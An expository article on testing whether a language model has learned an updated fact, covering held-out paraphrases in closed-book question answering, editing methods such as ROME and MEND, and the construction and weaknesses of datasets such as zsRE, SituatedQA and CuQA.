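# Testing whether a language model has learned an updated fact: held-out paraphrases in closed-book question answering

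## Closed-book question answering and the updating of facts

As a language model learns to predict text, it stores many facts in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Given only the question "What is the capital of Namibia?", a model can often produce "Windhoek". Some stored facts are wrong from the start, and others go out of date, for example when a company changes its chief executive. Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers look for cheaper ways to change what a trained model answers about chosen facts. They call this knowledge editing, or model editing.

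The usual way to test whether a model has learned an updated fact is to ask for it in wording that was not in the training data (a held-out paraphrase), without supplying any documents from which the model could copy the answer. Repeating the training question shows little, because a model can learn to return a fixed answer to a fixed string of words.

### Facts and their wordings

Researchers who study editing usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, give the example (Dante, born-in, Florence). They wrote one template for each relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]", blanked out the object, and counted a model as knowing the fact if it could fill the blank correctly. Using a different template improved the same model's answers for some relations and worsened them for others. They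 concluded that such a test gives a lower bound on what a model has stored.

An update changes the triple $(s, r, o^c)$ to $(s, r, o^*)$, keeping the subject $s$ and the relation $r$ but replacing the old object $o^c$ with the new object $o^*$. The difficulty starts because a model has to learn this change from particular sentences, while the triple itself contains no wording. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) presents expert-checked wordings for 38 relations, with an average of 8.63 per relation. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that equivalent inputs can also differ in syntax, morphology, genre or even language.

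### Answering without documents

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) named closed-book question answering in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* They trained T5, a family of Google models, to answer questions without a passage to read or documents to search, so correct answers had to come from the model's parameters. In reading comprehension, an older task, a model receives a passage that contains the answer. In open-domain question answering, it receives no such passage but may search a collection of documents, like a student in an open-book exam.

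In a comparison reported in *Neural Knowledge Bank for Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), nearly all of a model's score depended on what it had stored before this last round of training, rather than on answers learned from the question-answer pairs themselves. A T5 model with 220 million parameters scored 26.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real web queries, while a model of the same design that skipped the initial training on large amounts of text scored 0.4%.

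A closed-book test of an update isolates the model's stored knowledge because it provides no documents. If a retrieved article contains the new answer, a correct response may only show that the model can read the article. A closed-book test doesn't show whether retrieval would have been a better remedy for stale facts, though it often is.

Roberts and colleagues also encountered the need for updating, because some answers change over time. They inspected 150 answers that automatic scoring had marked wrong and found 17 questions that nobody could answer without knowing the relevant date or article. When asked "who is the secretary of state for northern ireland", the model answered James Brokenshire, but the reference answer was Karen Bradley. They noted that their approach gave no way to explicitly update or remove a fact.

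### Adding, replacing and correcting

Adding a fact gives the model an answer it lacked, for example about a company that opened after training ended. Replacing a fact changes an answer that was right until some date. *Plug-and-Play Adaptation for Continuously-updated QA* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2022) treats adding and replacing as separate scenarios in its task, CuQA. Correcting an error changes an answer that was never right. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021), a model answered "Namibia" when asked for the capital of Namibia, and an edit changed the answer to "Windhoek".

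When a model fails a paraphrase test on a newly added fact, it has no earlier answer to fall back on, so its response is a guess and is hard to interpret. If the update replaced or corrected a fact, the model may give the old answer, which is more informative than a guess.

Researchers also deliberately insert false facts into models for experiments. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used false facts because earlier benchmarks often tested changes that the model already rated as likely, which makes editing look easier than it is.

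### Ways of making the change

The simplest way to update a fact is fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the new question and answer. Each step adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss $-\log p_\theta(a \mid x)$, which raises the probability of answer $a$ given question $x$. The loss does not include other wordings of the question or other facts. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, report that fine-tuning on a single example tends to overfit, even with a limit on how far the parameters may move, and that performance suffers on both paraphrases and unrelated questions. In their experiments, mixing in the original training data preserved unrelated answers better, but the edit still did not generalize enough to paraphrases. This approach also requires keeping the original data.

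Added modules and memories leave the original parameters alone. Dai and colleagues attached 3,072 extra memory slots to the last feed-forward layer of T5's decoder, about 5 million parameters, and injected new knowledge by training only those. Lee and colleagues put a switch in front of their added module. If $f$ is an original layer and $g$ the added one, the output is

$$h = f(x) + \sigma(q)\, g(x),$$

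where $\sigma(q)$ is 1 if the incoming question $q$ is similar enough to one of the stored training questions (a cosine similarity of at least 0.9) and 0 otherwise. Other systems keep the edits in a list outside the model. In SERAC, as Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, describe it, a classifier estimates whether a question falls under a stored edit, and a second model answers those that do. With designs of this kind a paraphrase tests the switch as much as the storage. If the switch fails to match the new wording to the stored question, the original model answers as before.

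A trained editor is a second network that learns how to change the first. De Cao and colleagues' KnowledgeEditor, a network $g$ with its own parameters $\phi$, takes the question $x$, the old answer $y$ and the new answer $a$, and predicts a shift in the weights:

$$\theta' = \theta + g(x, y, a; \phi).$$

One model editor was trained on many sample edits to make the new answer likely while keeping the model's output on other questions within a margin of what it was. MEND, by Mitchell and colleagues, transforms the fine-tuning gradient into a more targeted update. For a $d \times d$ weight matrix, the gradient has $d^2$ entries, and $d is around 10,000 in some models. For a single token, however, the gradient is the outer product of two vectors of length $d$, so MEND's small networks need only $2d$ numbers as input. MEND's training loss already rewards correct answers to reworded questions,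 but the sample edits used in training are separate from those in the test.

Locate-then-edit methods begin by asking where in the network a fact sits. Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They then added noise to the subject's name so that the answer was lost, and restored the internal states one at a time to see which of them brought "Seattle" back. Feed-forward modules in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, had a large effect. Their method, ROME, treats a weight matrix $W$ in such a module as a lookup table. It computes a key vector $k_*$ for the subject, searches for a value vector $v_*$ that makes the model produce the new object, and then solves for the new matrix $\hat{W}$ that disturbs the other entries least:

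$$\text{minimise } \lVert \hat{W}K - V \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*,$$

where $K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values already in the table. The key comes from the subject's name, averaged over several random preceding texts, and not from any one question, which gives some reason to expect the edit to carry over to new wordings. It does not carry over to the reverse direction. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need two separate edits.

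Early papers reported near-perfect scores for several of these methods. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) let the edited models write out their answers freely and found that every weight-changing method scored well below that. Most collapsed when edits were applied in sequence. AlphaEdit, a locate-then-edit method that held up better, reached 69.5% on the edited questions and 55.5% on paraphrases with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A simple system that retrieves the new facts as text did better than every weight-changing method, but it is open-book, so its scores don't measure what the model's parameters hold.

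### A memorised string or a changed fact

Suppose company X replaces its chief executive, Anna Berg, with Tomas Ruiz. A developer trains a model on the question "Who is the chief executive of X?" with the answer "Tomas Ruiz", and the model learns to give that answer. But when a user asks "Who runs X?", the model answers "Anna Berg".

One explanation of the first success is that training tied the new name to a string of words. The model should then give the new name for the training question and near copies of it, and give the old name more often as the wording moves further away. The other explanation is that training changed the fact, so that whatever the model draws on to answer questions about who heads X now leads to Ruiz. The model should then answer "Ruiz" to new wordings about as often as to the training question. The reply "Anna Berg" counts against this second explanation. Meng and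 colleagues make the same distinction between robust storage of a fact and "superficial regurgitation of target words". After MEND or either of two other methods was used to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the edited model placed him in medicine or in physics depending on the prompt.

A single failed paraphrase is weak evidence that a model hasn't learned an updated fact, because unedited models also change their answers with the wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on checked paraphrases of benchmark questions, with random sampling switched off. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than about 5 percentage points. But for GPT-3.5 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, 39.8% of the paraphrase sets contained answers with different grades. The comparison between original and paraphrased questions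 therefore has to cover many facts, and some loss of accuracy on paraphrases is normal even when the model has learned the new fact.

Ren and colleagues' results on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, include a nearly pure example of each pattern. Before editing, the model gave the target answer to 3% of the edited questions and 3% of their paraphrases. GRACE, which keeps its edits in a codebook beside the original weights, raised the figure for the edited questions to 31% but left the paraphrases at 3%, as expected if the model had only memorised a string. ROME raised the figures to 36% for the edited questions and 42% for the paraphrases, but it also cut the score on unrelated questions from 15.5% to 3%. Paraphrase scores alone can't reveal that damage, or show whether a model has begun to name Ruiz as the head of every company.

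### The four basic measures

De Cao and colleagues proposed four measures that together cover these outcomes. Let $\hat{y}(x;\theta)$ be a model's answer to question $x$ when its parameters are $\theta$, and let $\theta'$ be the parameters after the edit. Each revision is a triple $\langle x, y, a\rangle$ of the question, the old answer and the intended new answer. In the example these are "Who is the chief executive of X?", "Anna Berg" and "Tomas Ruiz". The set of all revisions is $\mathcal{D}$. Each question $x$ also has a set $\mathcal{P}^x$ of equivalent questions, such as "Who runs X?", and a set $\mathcal{O}^x$ of other questions $x'$, each paired with the model's answer $y'$ before the edit.

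Success rate is the share of revised questions that now get the new answer:

$$\text{success} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\langle x,y,a\rangle \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}(x;\theta') = a\}.$$

Here $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces holds and 0 if not. Equivalence accuracy applies the same test to the rewordings, and is the measure on which a memorised string and a changed fact come apart:

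$$\text{equivalence} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}^x|}\sum_{\hat{x} \in \mathcal{P}^x} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}(\hat{x};\theta') = a\}.$$

Retain accuracy is the share of other questions whose answers stay as they were:

$$\text{retain} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}^x|}\sum_{\langle x',y'\rangle \in \mathcal{O}^x} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}(x';\theta') = y'\}.$$

The last two formulas are for one revision, and a study averages them over all of its revisions. Performance deterioration compares accuracy against the correct answers on a test set before and after the edit:

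$$\text{deterioration} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of } f(\cdot;\theta')}{\text{accuracy of } f(\cdot;\theta)}.$$

If accuracy falls from 40% to 38%, the relative drop is $1 - 38/40 = 0.05$. The relative drop can stay at zero while retain accuracy falls, because an edit that replaces one wrong answer with another changes the model's behaviour but not its accuracy. De Cao and colleagues wanted both figures because users of a deployed model may have tested its existing answers and come to rely on them.

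Later papers mostly use other names for the first three. Both sets of names in the table below are still in use. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) uses reliability, generality and locality, and *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) uses efficacy, paraphrase and neighborhood scores.

| De Cao and colleagues | Questions put to the model | Later names |
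|---|---|---|
| Success rate | The edited question itself | Reliability; efficacy |
| Equivalence accuracy | Rewordings of it | Generalisation; generality; paraphrase score |
| Retain accuracy | Questions about other facts | Locality; specificity; neighborhood score |

The names of these measures can mislead. De Cao and colleagues use "generality" in a different sense, to mean a method's ability to edit models that were not specially prepared for editing. Mitchell and colleagues average results on the edited question and its rewordings into one figure, "edit success". With one rewording per fact, a model that had memorised the answer only to the exact wording of the edited question would still score 50%.

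Meng and colleagues use the name "efficacy" for two tests, one easier than the other. On zsRE, a set of questions built from relations, the new object must be the model's top prediction. On their own set of false facts, the new object only has to be more probable than the old one. A model that gave the new object, Ruiz, a probability of 3%, the old object, Berg, 2% and a third person 40% would fail the first test but pass the second.

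## Where the questions come from

Testing whether a model has learned an updated fact requires a question with a known answer, at least one other wording of that question, and, if the fact has changed, the old answer. Most studies either generate their questions from a database of facts or collect queries that people typed into a search engine. Generated questions can come in several wordings, but they often don't concern a fact that really changed. Search queries can, but each comes in only one wording. Lee and colleagues used both kinds in CuQA, taking generated questions from zsRE and search queries from Natural Questions and SituatedQA.

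### zsRE: questions generated from relations

The name zsRE is short for zero-shot relation extraction. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) built the set for *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, which was about filling gaps in a database by reading text, not about updates. They wanted a program that could do this even for relations absent from its training data, so they turned each gap into a question. To find out where Turing studied, for example, the program receives a sentence about him and the question "Which university did Turing graduate from?", and picks the answer out of the sentence.

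The facts came from Wikidata, a free database that people and bots edit. An earlier dataset had matched Wikidata facts to the Wikipedia articles about their subjects. From each article, Levy and colleagues took the first sentence that contained both the subject and the answer, assuming that it stated the fact. This wasn't always true, and some relations ended up with unusable sentences.

Writing a separate question for each fact would have cost far too much, so crowd workers wrote question templates that work for every fact of a relation. A worker saw four example sentences for one relation, with an X in place of the subject and the answer underlined. For the relation "country", one was "X, the capital of Mexico, is the most populous city in North America", with "Mexico" underlined. The worker had to write a question about X that the underlined words answered in all four sentences. "In which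 country is X?" meets this requirement, but "Where is X?" does not, because "North America" would also be a correct reply.

Each relation had three sets of sentences, with three workers per set, and each worker wrote three templates per set. Levy and colleagues ran the task twice, once showing the relation's name and once hiding it. This allowed for 54 templates per relation, of which an average of 40 were distinct.

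To verify the templates, Levy and colleagues then filled each one with a new subject, showed it to workers beside a new sentence, and asked for the answer or a note that the sentence contained none. They kept a template only if workers answered correctly in at least 6 of 10 cases. They chose this lenient threshold because many workers found the right answer but marked an extra word, such as "American businessman" for "businessman". They also required a minimum average overlap with the correct words. Of the 178 original relations, 58 had no template left after this check. The other 120 had 1,192 templates, or about ten each, and the whole effort cost roughly $1,250.

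Three of the templates for the relation *educated_at* are:

- Where did x graduate from?
- In which university did x study?
- What is x's alma mater?

With Albert Einstein as x, the last template becomes "What is Albert Einstein's alma mater?", and the answer in the accompanying sentence is the University of Zürich. Filling every template with every matching subject produced more than 30 million examples. This suits a paraphrase test because a researcher can train on one template and keep another for testing, as Levy and colleagues did with their reading program. The wordings take little effort to produce because each is written for a relation and reused for every subject, so the same ten or so recur for every person in the set.

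### Removing the sentence

De Cao and colleagues turned zsRE into a closed-book dataset by leaving out the sentence that accompanies each question. They preferred it to Natural Questions and other popular datasets because it includes question paraphrases written by people.

Levy and colleagues had kept the relations in the training and test data separate to see how a program handles a new relation. This only complicates a test of editing, so De Cao and colleagues also re-split the data to give both parts the same distribution. The version they started from had 147,909 training and 3,724 validation instances. The re-split version, with all paraphrases included, had 244,173 and 27,644. Later editing papers commonly cite Levy and colleagues for zsRE, although the closed-book task differs a good deal from the original one.

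Only about 30% of the data had human paraphrases, even though relations have ten templates on average. De Cao and colleagues generated more paraphrases by machine-translating questions into German and back, a method called back-translation.

Removing the sentence can also change what a question means. One zsRE question is "András Dombai plays for what team?", and its sentence described him as currently playing for FC Tatabánya. Without the sentence, the right answer depends on the date, which the question doesn't give. Some templates stop being equivalent. The workers who verified them could see a sentence, so they picked the same words from it to answer "Where did x graduate from?" and "In which university did x study?" For someone who left one university without a degree and finished at another, the two questions have different correct answers. A model that answers them differently may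 be right both times, but a paraphrase test will count one answer as a failure.

A larger limitation is that zsRE doesn't record changes to facts, so De Cao and colleagues had to invent the updates. They let the model list several candidate answers to a question, set aside its top choice, and used the others as new answers. This tends to give a plausible replacement, such as one person for another, but it doesn't reflect a real change in the world. Lee and colleagues objected that such answers may be unrealistic, and wanted updates that people had annotated from a recent source.

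### Natural Questions: what people type into a search engine

The questions in *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) started as anonymised Google queries of eight words or more that several users had entered within a short period. The researchers used simple rules to pick out queries that looked like questions, such as those that began with "who", "when" or "where" and a suitable verb. They kept a query if Google returned a Wikipedia page among its first five results.

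An annotator then judged whether the question was good, meaning that it asked for facts, was unambiguous, and made no false assumption. If so, the annotator looked for a passage on the Wikipedia page that answered it, and for a short answer within that passage. For "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", the short answer is "jet-black". Annotators rejected 14% of the questions as bad, and found a short answer or a yes-or-no answer for 36%.

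The full set has 307,373 training examples. Closed-book studies use a smaller version called NQ-Open, because a model that can't see the page can't be expected to reproduce a paragraph from it. In the common set-up that Roberts and colleagues describe, researchers ignore questions whose answers are longer than five tokens (words or pieces of words) and accept a reply that matches any annotator's answer. *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (2026) lists 87,925 training and 3,610 validation questions in NQ-Open.

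Natural Questions records one answer per question as of when it was annotated. It can supply facts that a model should keep, but on its own it can't show which answers have since changed.

### SituatedQA: adding dates to the answers

Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SituatedQA*, searched existing question sets for questions whose answers depend on when someone asks them. They took about 9,000 questions from Natural Questions and three similar sets, and asked three annotators whether each was time-dependent (yes, maybe or no). A question counted as time-dependent if at least two annotators said yes. Zhang and Choi discarded questions with split votes or a majority of maybes, about 11% of the data.

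The annotators' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.62, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The task can be hard because an annotator may have to know a country's history to say whether its capital has ever moved. Agreement was higher on questions with answers in Wikipedia tables (0.68) than on queries from MS MARCO, a set drawn from the Bing search engine (0.45).

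Crowd workers then wrote short timelines for the time-dependent questions from NQ-Open, using a copy of English Wikipedia from 20 February 2021. The timelines give the current answer, the previous answer, and the dates on which each began and ended. For "Who made the most three point shots in the NBA?", the dataset lists Reggie Miller for 2005 and Ray Allen for 2014. It covers about 2,400 questions with about 4,000 answers. Because it includes previous answers, researchers can also check whether a model still gives the old one.

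A second worker checked the timelines in the development and test portions of the data and marked only 70% of the dated answers as correct. Nobody checked the timelines in the training portion, so anyone who uses it as a source of updates should expect some of the "new" facts to be wrong.

The set also contains more time-dependent questions than ordinary search traffic. Zhang and Choi sampled many questions with answers in tables because 42% of annotators' votes on those questions were yes, against 11% on questions with answers in ordinary paragraphs. They estimate that roughly 16.5% of all NQ-Open questions have answers that depend on time or place.

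### Time-dependent does not mean changed

A time-dependent question has an answer that can change with the date, but the answer may not have changed since a particular model's training data ended. For example, the holder of a sporting record may stay the same for twenty years.

Zhang and Choi compared 476 answers that were correct as of February 2021 with the answers from 2018, the year they give for the collection of Natural Questions. They found that 267 were the same and 209 had changed. They then put the questions to a closed-book BART model trained on text up to February 2019 and on NQ-Open's question-answer pairs. It correctly answered 28.8% of the questions whose answers had stayed the same and 5.3% of those whose answers had changed.

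The low score on changed facts is unsurprising, since the model had seen almost nothing written after the changes. The 11 or so correct answers may be lucky guesses or concern changes in the first weeks of 2019. Further training on SituatedQA's training questions raised the score on changed facts only to 6.7%. Those questions are about other facts, and a model can't work out who holds one office from learning that others have new holders.

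If a developer treated all 476 answers as updates, the model would score about 18% before receiving any update, and roughly 77 of its 88 correct answers would concern facts that had not changed. The developer could easily credit the update with knowledge the model already had. The model also got 71% of the questions about unchanged facts wrong, so a wrong answer to a time-dependent question often reflects missing knowledge rather than outdated knowledge.

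Which facts count as changed also depends on the model. In *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering*, Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2022) tested Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and training data up to November 2020. Most of the changes that BART had missed had happened by then, so they picked out 80 SituatedQA questions about 2021 and later. Without documents, Gopher answered 15.8% of these correctly, compared with 26.3% of the full development set. The first figure is rough because it is based on only 80 questions, but the gap is in the same direction as in Zhang and Choi's analysis.

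SituatedQA's "current" answers are out of date for a model trained in 2025 or 2026. Ray Allen held the three-point record in February 2021, but Stephen Curry passed him that December. A developer who used the set to update a recent model could replace a correct answer with an outdated one.

### How the two sources compare

| | zsRE | Natural Questions with SituatedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Over 30 million examples originally; about 272,000 in the closed-book version | About 91,500 questions in NQ-Open; about 2,400 with timelines |
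| Naturalness | Templates filled with names | Real searches |
| Wordings per fact | About ten templates per relation, but human paraphrases for only 30% of the closed-book data | One |
| Main cause of ambiguity | The missing sentence | Vague or open-ended queries |
| Age | Published in 2017 | Questions from about 2018; answers as of February 2021 |
| Real changes | None recorded | Previous and current answers, with dates |

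Ambiguity is a bigger problem for the search queries than the table suggests. Zhang and Choi compared their workers' answers with the original Natural Questions answers for the same period, and only about 40% matched exactly. Of the 50 mismatches they examined, 70% came from questions with several right answers, such as "Three movies made from Agatha Christie's novels", or from one answer written in two forms, such as "Wilt Chamberlain" and "Chamberlain, Wilt". Only 12% were annotation errors. When a model fails on a question like this after an update, the failure may be weak evidence of what it has learned.

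zsRE is therefore the better choice for finding out whether a new answer carries over to other wordings, and SituatedQA for finding out whether a method can handle changes that really happened. Neither does both well. Since neither Natural Questions nor SituatedQA has paraphrases, Lee and colleagues had to generate them by back-translation, which means that the test with the most realistic facts has the least natural rewordings.

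### Newer question sets

Researchers still use the old sets heavily. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) lists zsRE and CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' collection of false facts, as the two main datasets for evaluating knowledge editors. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) also uses zsRE, with back-translated rewordings and unrelated questions from Natural Questions. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) builds an editing set called QAEdit from Natural Questions and two other established question sets. This makes the questions more natural but doesn't supply changed facts.

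WikiBigEdit is the largest of the newer sets. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) compared successive copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024 and turned the differences into 506,035 question-answer pairs. They dropped cases where a subject and relation had several possible objects, which removes one source of ambiguity. One language model wrote the questions, and another reworded each one plainly and in the voices of characters such as a detective or a pirate. WikiBigEdit is on the scale of zsRE but uses more recent data, and its software can add data from later months.

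But a change in Wikidata is not always a change in the world. One WikiBigEdit question asks for the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, who died in the twelfth century. In *WiDiff*, Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues (2026) note that changes to such databases may reflect real events, corrections of errors, or vandalism. Thede and colleagues put updated and newly added facts in one group, and had dates for only 10,409 of the pairs, about 2%. For most of the rest, a researcher can't easily tell whether a model should have had an earlier answer. The models Thede and colleagues tested failed on 82% of the questions, but these failures include both stale knowledge and facts too obscure for the models to have learned.

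News quizzes have a similar weakness. *RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) collected new questions every week from three news sites and found that about 12% did not strictly need recent information. For instance, when Microsoft retired Internet Explorer, a quiz asked what year the browser first appeared.

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) deals directly with the question of what has changed for a given model. It has 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts, each with a timeline of successive holders and their dates, taken from a copy of Wikidata from April 2026. If $a^*(\phi, t)$ is the correct answer about fact $\phi$ at time $t$, the fact counts as changed for a model when

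$$a^*(\phi, \tau_\theta) \neq a^*(\phi, t_{\text{now}}),$$

where $\tau_\theta$ is the date on which the model's training data ends and $t_{\text{now}}$ is the date of the Wikidata copy. The same timeline can put a fact in the changed group for a model from 2022 and in the unchanged group for one from 2026. This is what SituatedQA's fixed threshold of 2018 can't do. The price is a narrow range, since the questions cover only four relations.

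Other recent question sets separate old and new knowledge by date or by event. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) has questions about facts from before 2024 and others about January 2024 to October 2025, so it suits a test of whether a model keeps old facts while learning new ones. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) describes two more sets from 2025: evolveQA, built from dated reports by cloud-computing companies and the World Health Organization, and DynaQuest, built from changes to the fact boxes in Wikipedia articles. *ViAdminShift* (2026) covers Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. It keeps the answers from before the reform and includes administrative units that the reform didn't change, so a researcher can compare changed and unchanged facts of the same kind. Its questions test models as deployed, but the design would work just as well for comparing a model before and after an update.

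All question sets based on real-world changes go out of date as new models train on later text. Invented facts avoid this problem because no model can have already learned them. *KARLA* (2026) includes a set of invented facts that gives each of 400 entities from the database YAGO all the facts of another entity of the same type. Its training and test questions cover the same facts but use different templates. The test has 1,072 questions over 52 relations.

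*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) objects to invented changes. If an edit moves the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania, the new fact conflicts with many others the model has learned, and the model may fail for reasons that wouldn't arise with a real update. Swapping all of an entity's facts at once, as in *KARLA*, removes some of these conflicts but not those with facts about other entities. For example, if a person in the database is given a new spouse, the old spouse's entry still names that person.

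## Dividing the facts into source and target knowledge

After collecting a set of questions, researchers decide which facts the model should keep and which ones the update should add or change. In CuQA, Lee and colleagues call the facts to keep source knowledge ($\mathcal{K}_s$) and the facts to add or change target knowledge ($\mathcal{K}_t$). Each is a list of question-answer pairs and has a separate set of held-out paraphrases, $\mathcal{P}_s$ or $\mathcal{P}_t$, which ask about some of the same facts in different words and never appear in training.

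### The CuQA protocol

The protocol has three steps:

1. Train a model on $\mathcal{K}_s$. This gives the old model, $\theta^{old}$.
2. Train the old model on $\mathcal{K}_t$, without access to $\mathcal{K}_s$. This gives the new model, $\theta^{new}$.
3. Ask the new model the questions in $\mathcal{K}_s$, $\mathcal{K}_t$, $\mathcal{P}_s$ and $\mathcal{P}_t$, without any documents.

An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly. The scores on $\mathcal{K}_s$ and $\mathcal{K}_t$ come from the same questions the model trained on, and only the scores on $\mathcal{P}_s$ and $\mathcal{P}_t$ test other wordings.

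Withholding $\mathcal{K}_s$ in step 2 simulates the situation of a developer who can't afford to train on all the old data again. Lee and colleagues still used some source questions to decide when to stop training. They trained for up to 80 passes through the data and kept the version of the model with the best accuracy on 1,000 questions from each of $\mathcal{K}_s$ and $\mathcal{K}_t$. A developer with no source data couldn't choose the stopping point this way and would probably see more forgetting.

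The model is T5-large, which has 770 million parameters. For zsRE, Lee and colleagues trained it on $\mathcal{K}_s$ themselves. For Natural Questions, they downloaded a version that Google had already trained on that dataset. The sets have these sizes:

| | $\mathcal{K}_s$ | $\mathcal{P}_s$ | $\mathcal{K}_t$ | $\mathcal{P}_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE (Large) | 60,000 | 24,000 | 60,000 | 24,000 |
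| zsRE (Medium) | 60,000 | 24,000 | 30,000 | 12,000 |
| zsRE (Small) | 60,000 | 24,000 | 15,000 | 6,000 |
| Natural Questions with SituatedQA | 59,000 | 32,000 | 8,300 | 1,600 |

The design is meant to answer three questions. The first is whether a method can learn the target knowledge while retaining the source knowledge. The second is what happens when several sets of target knowledge arrive in sequence, which Lee and colleagues tested by splitting the 60,000 target questions of zsRE (Large) into four batches of 15,000 and training on one batch after another. The third is how the size of the update affects the results, which is why zsRE comes in three sizes with the same amount of source knowledge.

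These updates were far larger than those in editing studies of the time. With MEND, only 67% of 125 edits had succeeded when they accumulated in one model, and when Lee and colleagues tried KnowledgeEditor, none of 125 edits took effect. They therefore left editing methods out of their main comparison and compared fine-tuning with several kinds of added module.

At most 40% of the target facts in zsRE have a held-out paraphrase, and at most 19% of those in SituatedQA do. The SituatedQA set is also small. If a model answers about 90% of 1,600 questions correctly, the margin of error is roughly 1.5 percentage points either way, so a one-point difference between two methods could easily be due to chance.

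### Why the split is by fact

zsRE has several wordings for many of its facts. Suppose a researcher shuffled all the questions and put half in each group. "Where did Albert Einstein graduate from?" might land in $\mathcal{K}_s$ and "What is Albert Einstein's alma mater?" in $\mathcal{K}_t$. The model would learn the fact in step 1 and might answer the target question before the update had taught it anything. The source score would be unreliable too, because step 2 would remind the model of a fact that it was supposed to retain without help.

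Such leaks would be common. If a fact has $n$ wordings and each is equally likely to fall in either group, the probability that the fact ends up in both is

$$1 - 2^{\,1-n}.$$

If each wording of a fact were assigned at random, with equal probability, to the source knowledge $\mathcal{K}_s$ or the target knowledge $\mathcal{K}_t$, the chance of the fact appearing in both would be 50% with two wordings and 99.8% with ten. Lee and colleagues instead divide zsRE so that $\mathcal{K}_s$ and $\mathcal{K}_t$ share no facts. They keep all wordings of a fact on the same side and put one of them in the held-out set.

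Facts in $\mathcal{K}_s$ and $\mathcal{K}_t$ can still be related. The same question templates occur in both, and the same person may appear in $\mathcal{K}_s$ with a place of birth and in $\mathcal{K}_t$ with a nationality. A model that has learned the place of birth can often predict the nationality. Splitting by relation would remove some of this overlap, but the model would then have to handle new kinds of question as well as new facts.

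### Adding facts and replacing them

The zsRE split tests whether a model can add new facts, because $\mathcal{K}_s$ and $\mathcal{K}_t$ share none. Nothing in $\mathcal{K}_t$ contradicts anything in $\mathcal{K}_s$, so a model could in principle answer every question in both, and any drop in accuracy on $\mathcal{K}_s$ is a side effect of the update.

The split of Natural Questions and SituatedQA is meant to test whether a model can replace an old answer with a new one. The source answers date from about 2018 and the target answers from 2021. If a question were in both groups with different answers, no model could get both right, and every successful update would count as forgetting. Lee and colleagues therefore excluded from $\mathcal{K}_s$ the questions whose answers are outdated according to SituatedQA.

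This changed which questions they scored the model on, but not what the model had learned. According to Google, the downloaded model had trained on all of the Natural Questions training data, which would include the outdated answers. That suits a test of replacement, since a model can only replace an answer it has already learned. But Lee and colleagues don't report how often the old model gave the outdated answer, so some of the intended replacements may be additions.

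SituatedQA also covers only part of Natural Questions. If 16.5% of the questions depend on time or place, as Zhang and Choi estimate, the 87,925 training questions in NQ-Open include about 14,500 such questions. SituatedQA has timelines for about 2,400. Many stale answers probably remained in $\mathcal{K}_s$, where a model gets credit for repeating them. It is also unclear why $\mathcal{K}_s$ has only 59,000 questions, since removing 2,400 from 87,925 would leave about 85,500 and Lee and colleagues describe no other filter.

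The size of $\mathcal{K}_t$, 8,300 pairs, is harder to explain. Zhang and Choi made about 6,000 dated examples by pairing SituatedQA's roughly 4,000 answers with dates on which they were correct, and they added 6,700 examples from questions whose answers don't depend on time. Lee and colleagues write that $\mathcal{K}_t$ consists of the time-dependent pairs, but they don't explain why it has about 2,300 more pairs than there are dated examples.

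This makes it uncertain how many replacements the test contains. The updated models got about 95% of $\mathcal{K}_t$ right, which they couldn't have done if it repeated many questions with different answers and no dates. The questions may instead have included their dates, as in the "as of 2017" format that Zhang and Choi used for some experiments. In that case, some of the "new" answers are historical and replace nothing. If some of the 8,300 questions don't depend on time, their new answers are the same as their old ones. A score on this set is best treated as accuracy on a mixture of questions, not as a rate of successful replacement.

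### What the model could answer before the update

Lee and colleagues also put the target questions to the old model, which had not yet trained on them. Its accuracy at this stage is the pre-update score:

| | $\mathcal{K}_t$ | $\mathcal{P}_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| zsRE (Large) | 25.7% | 28.5% |
| Natural Questions with SituatedQA | 35.3% | 33.7% |

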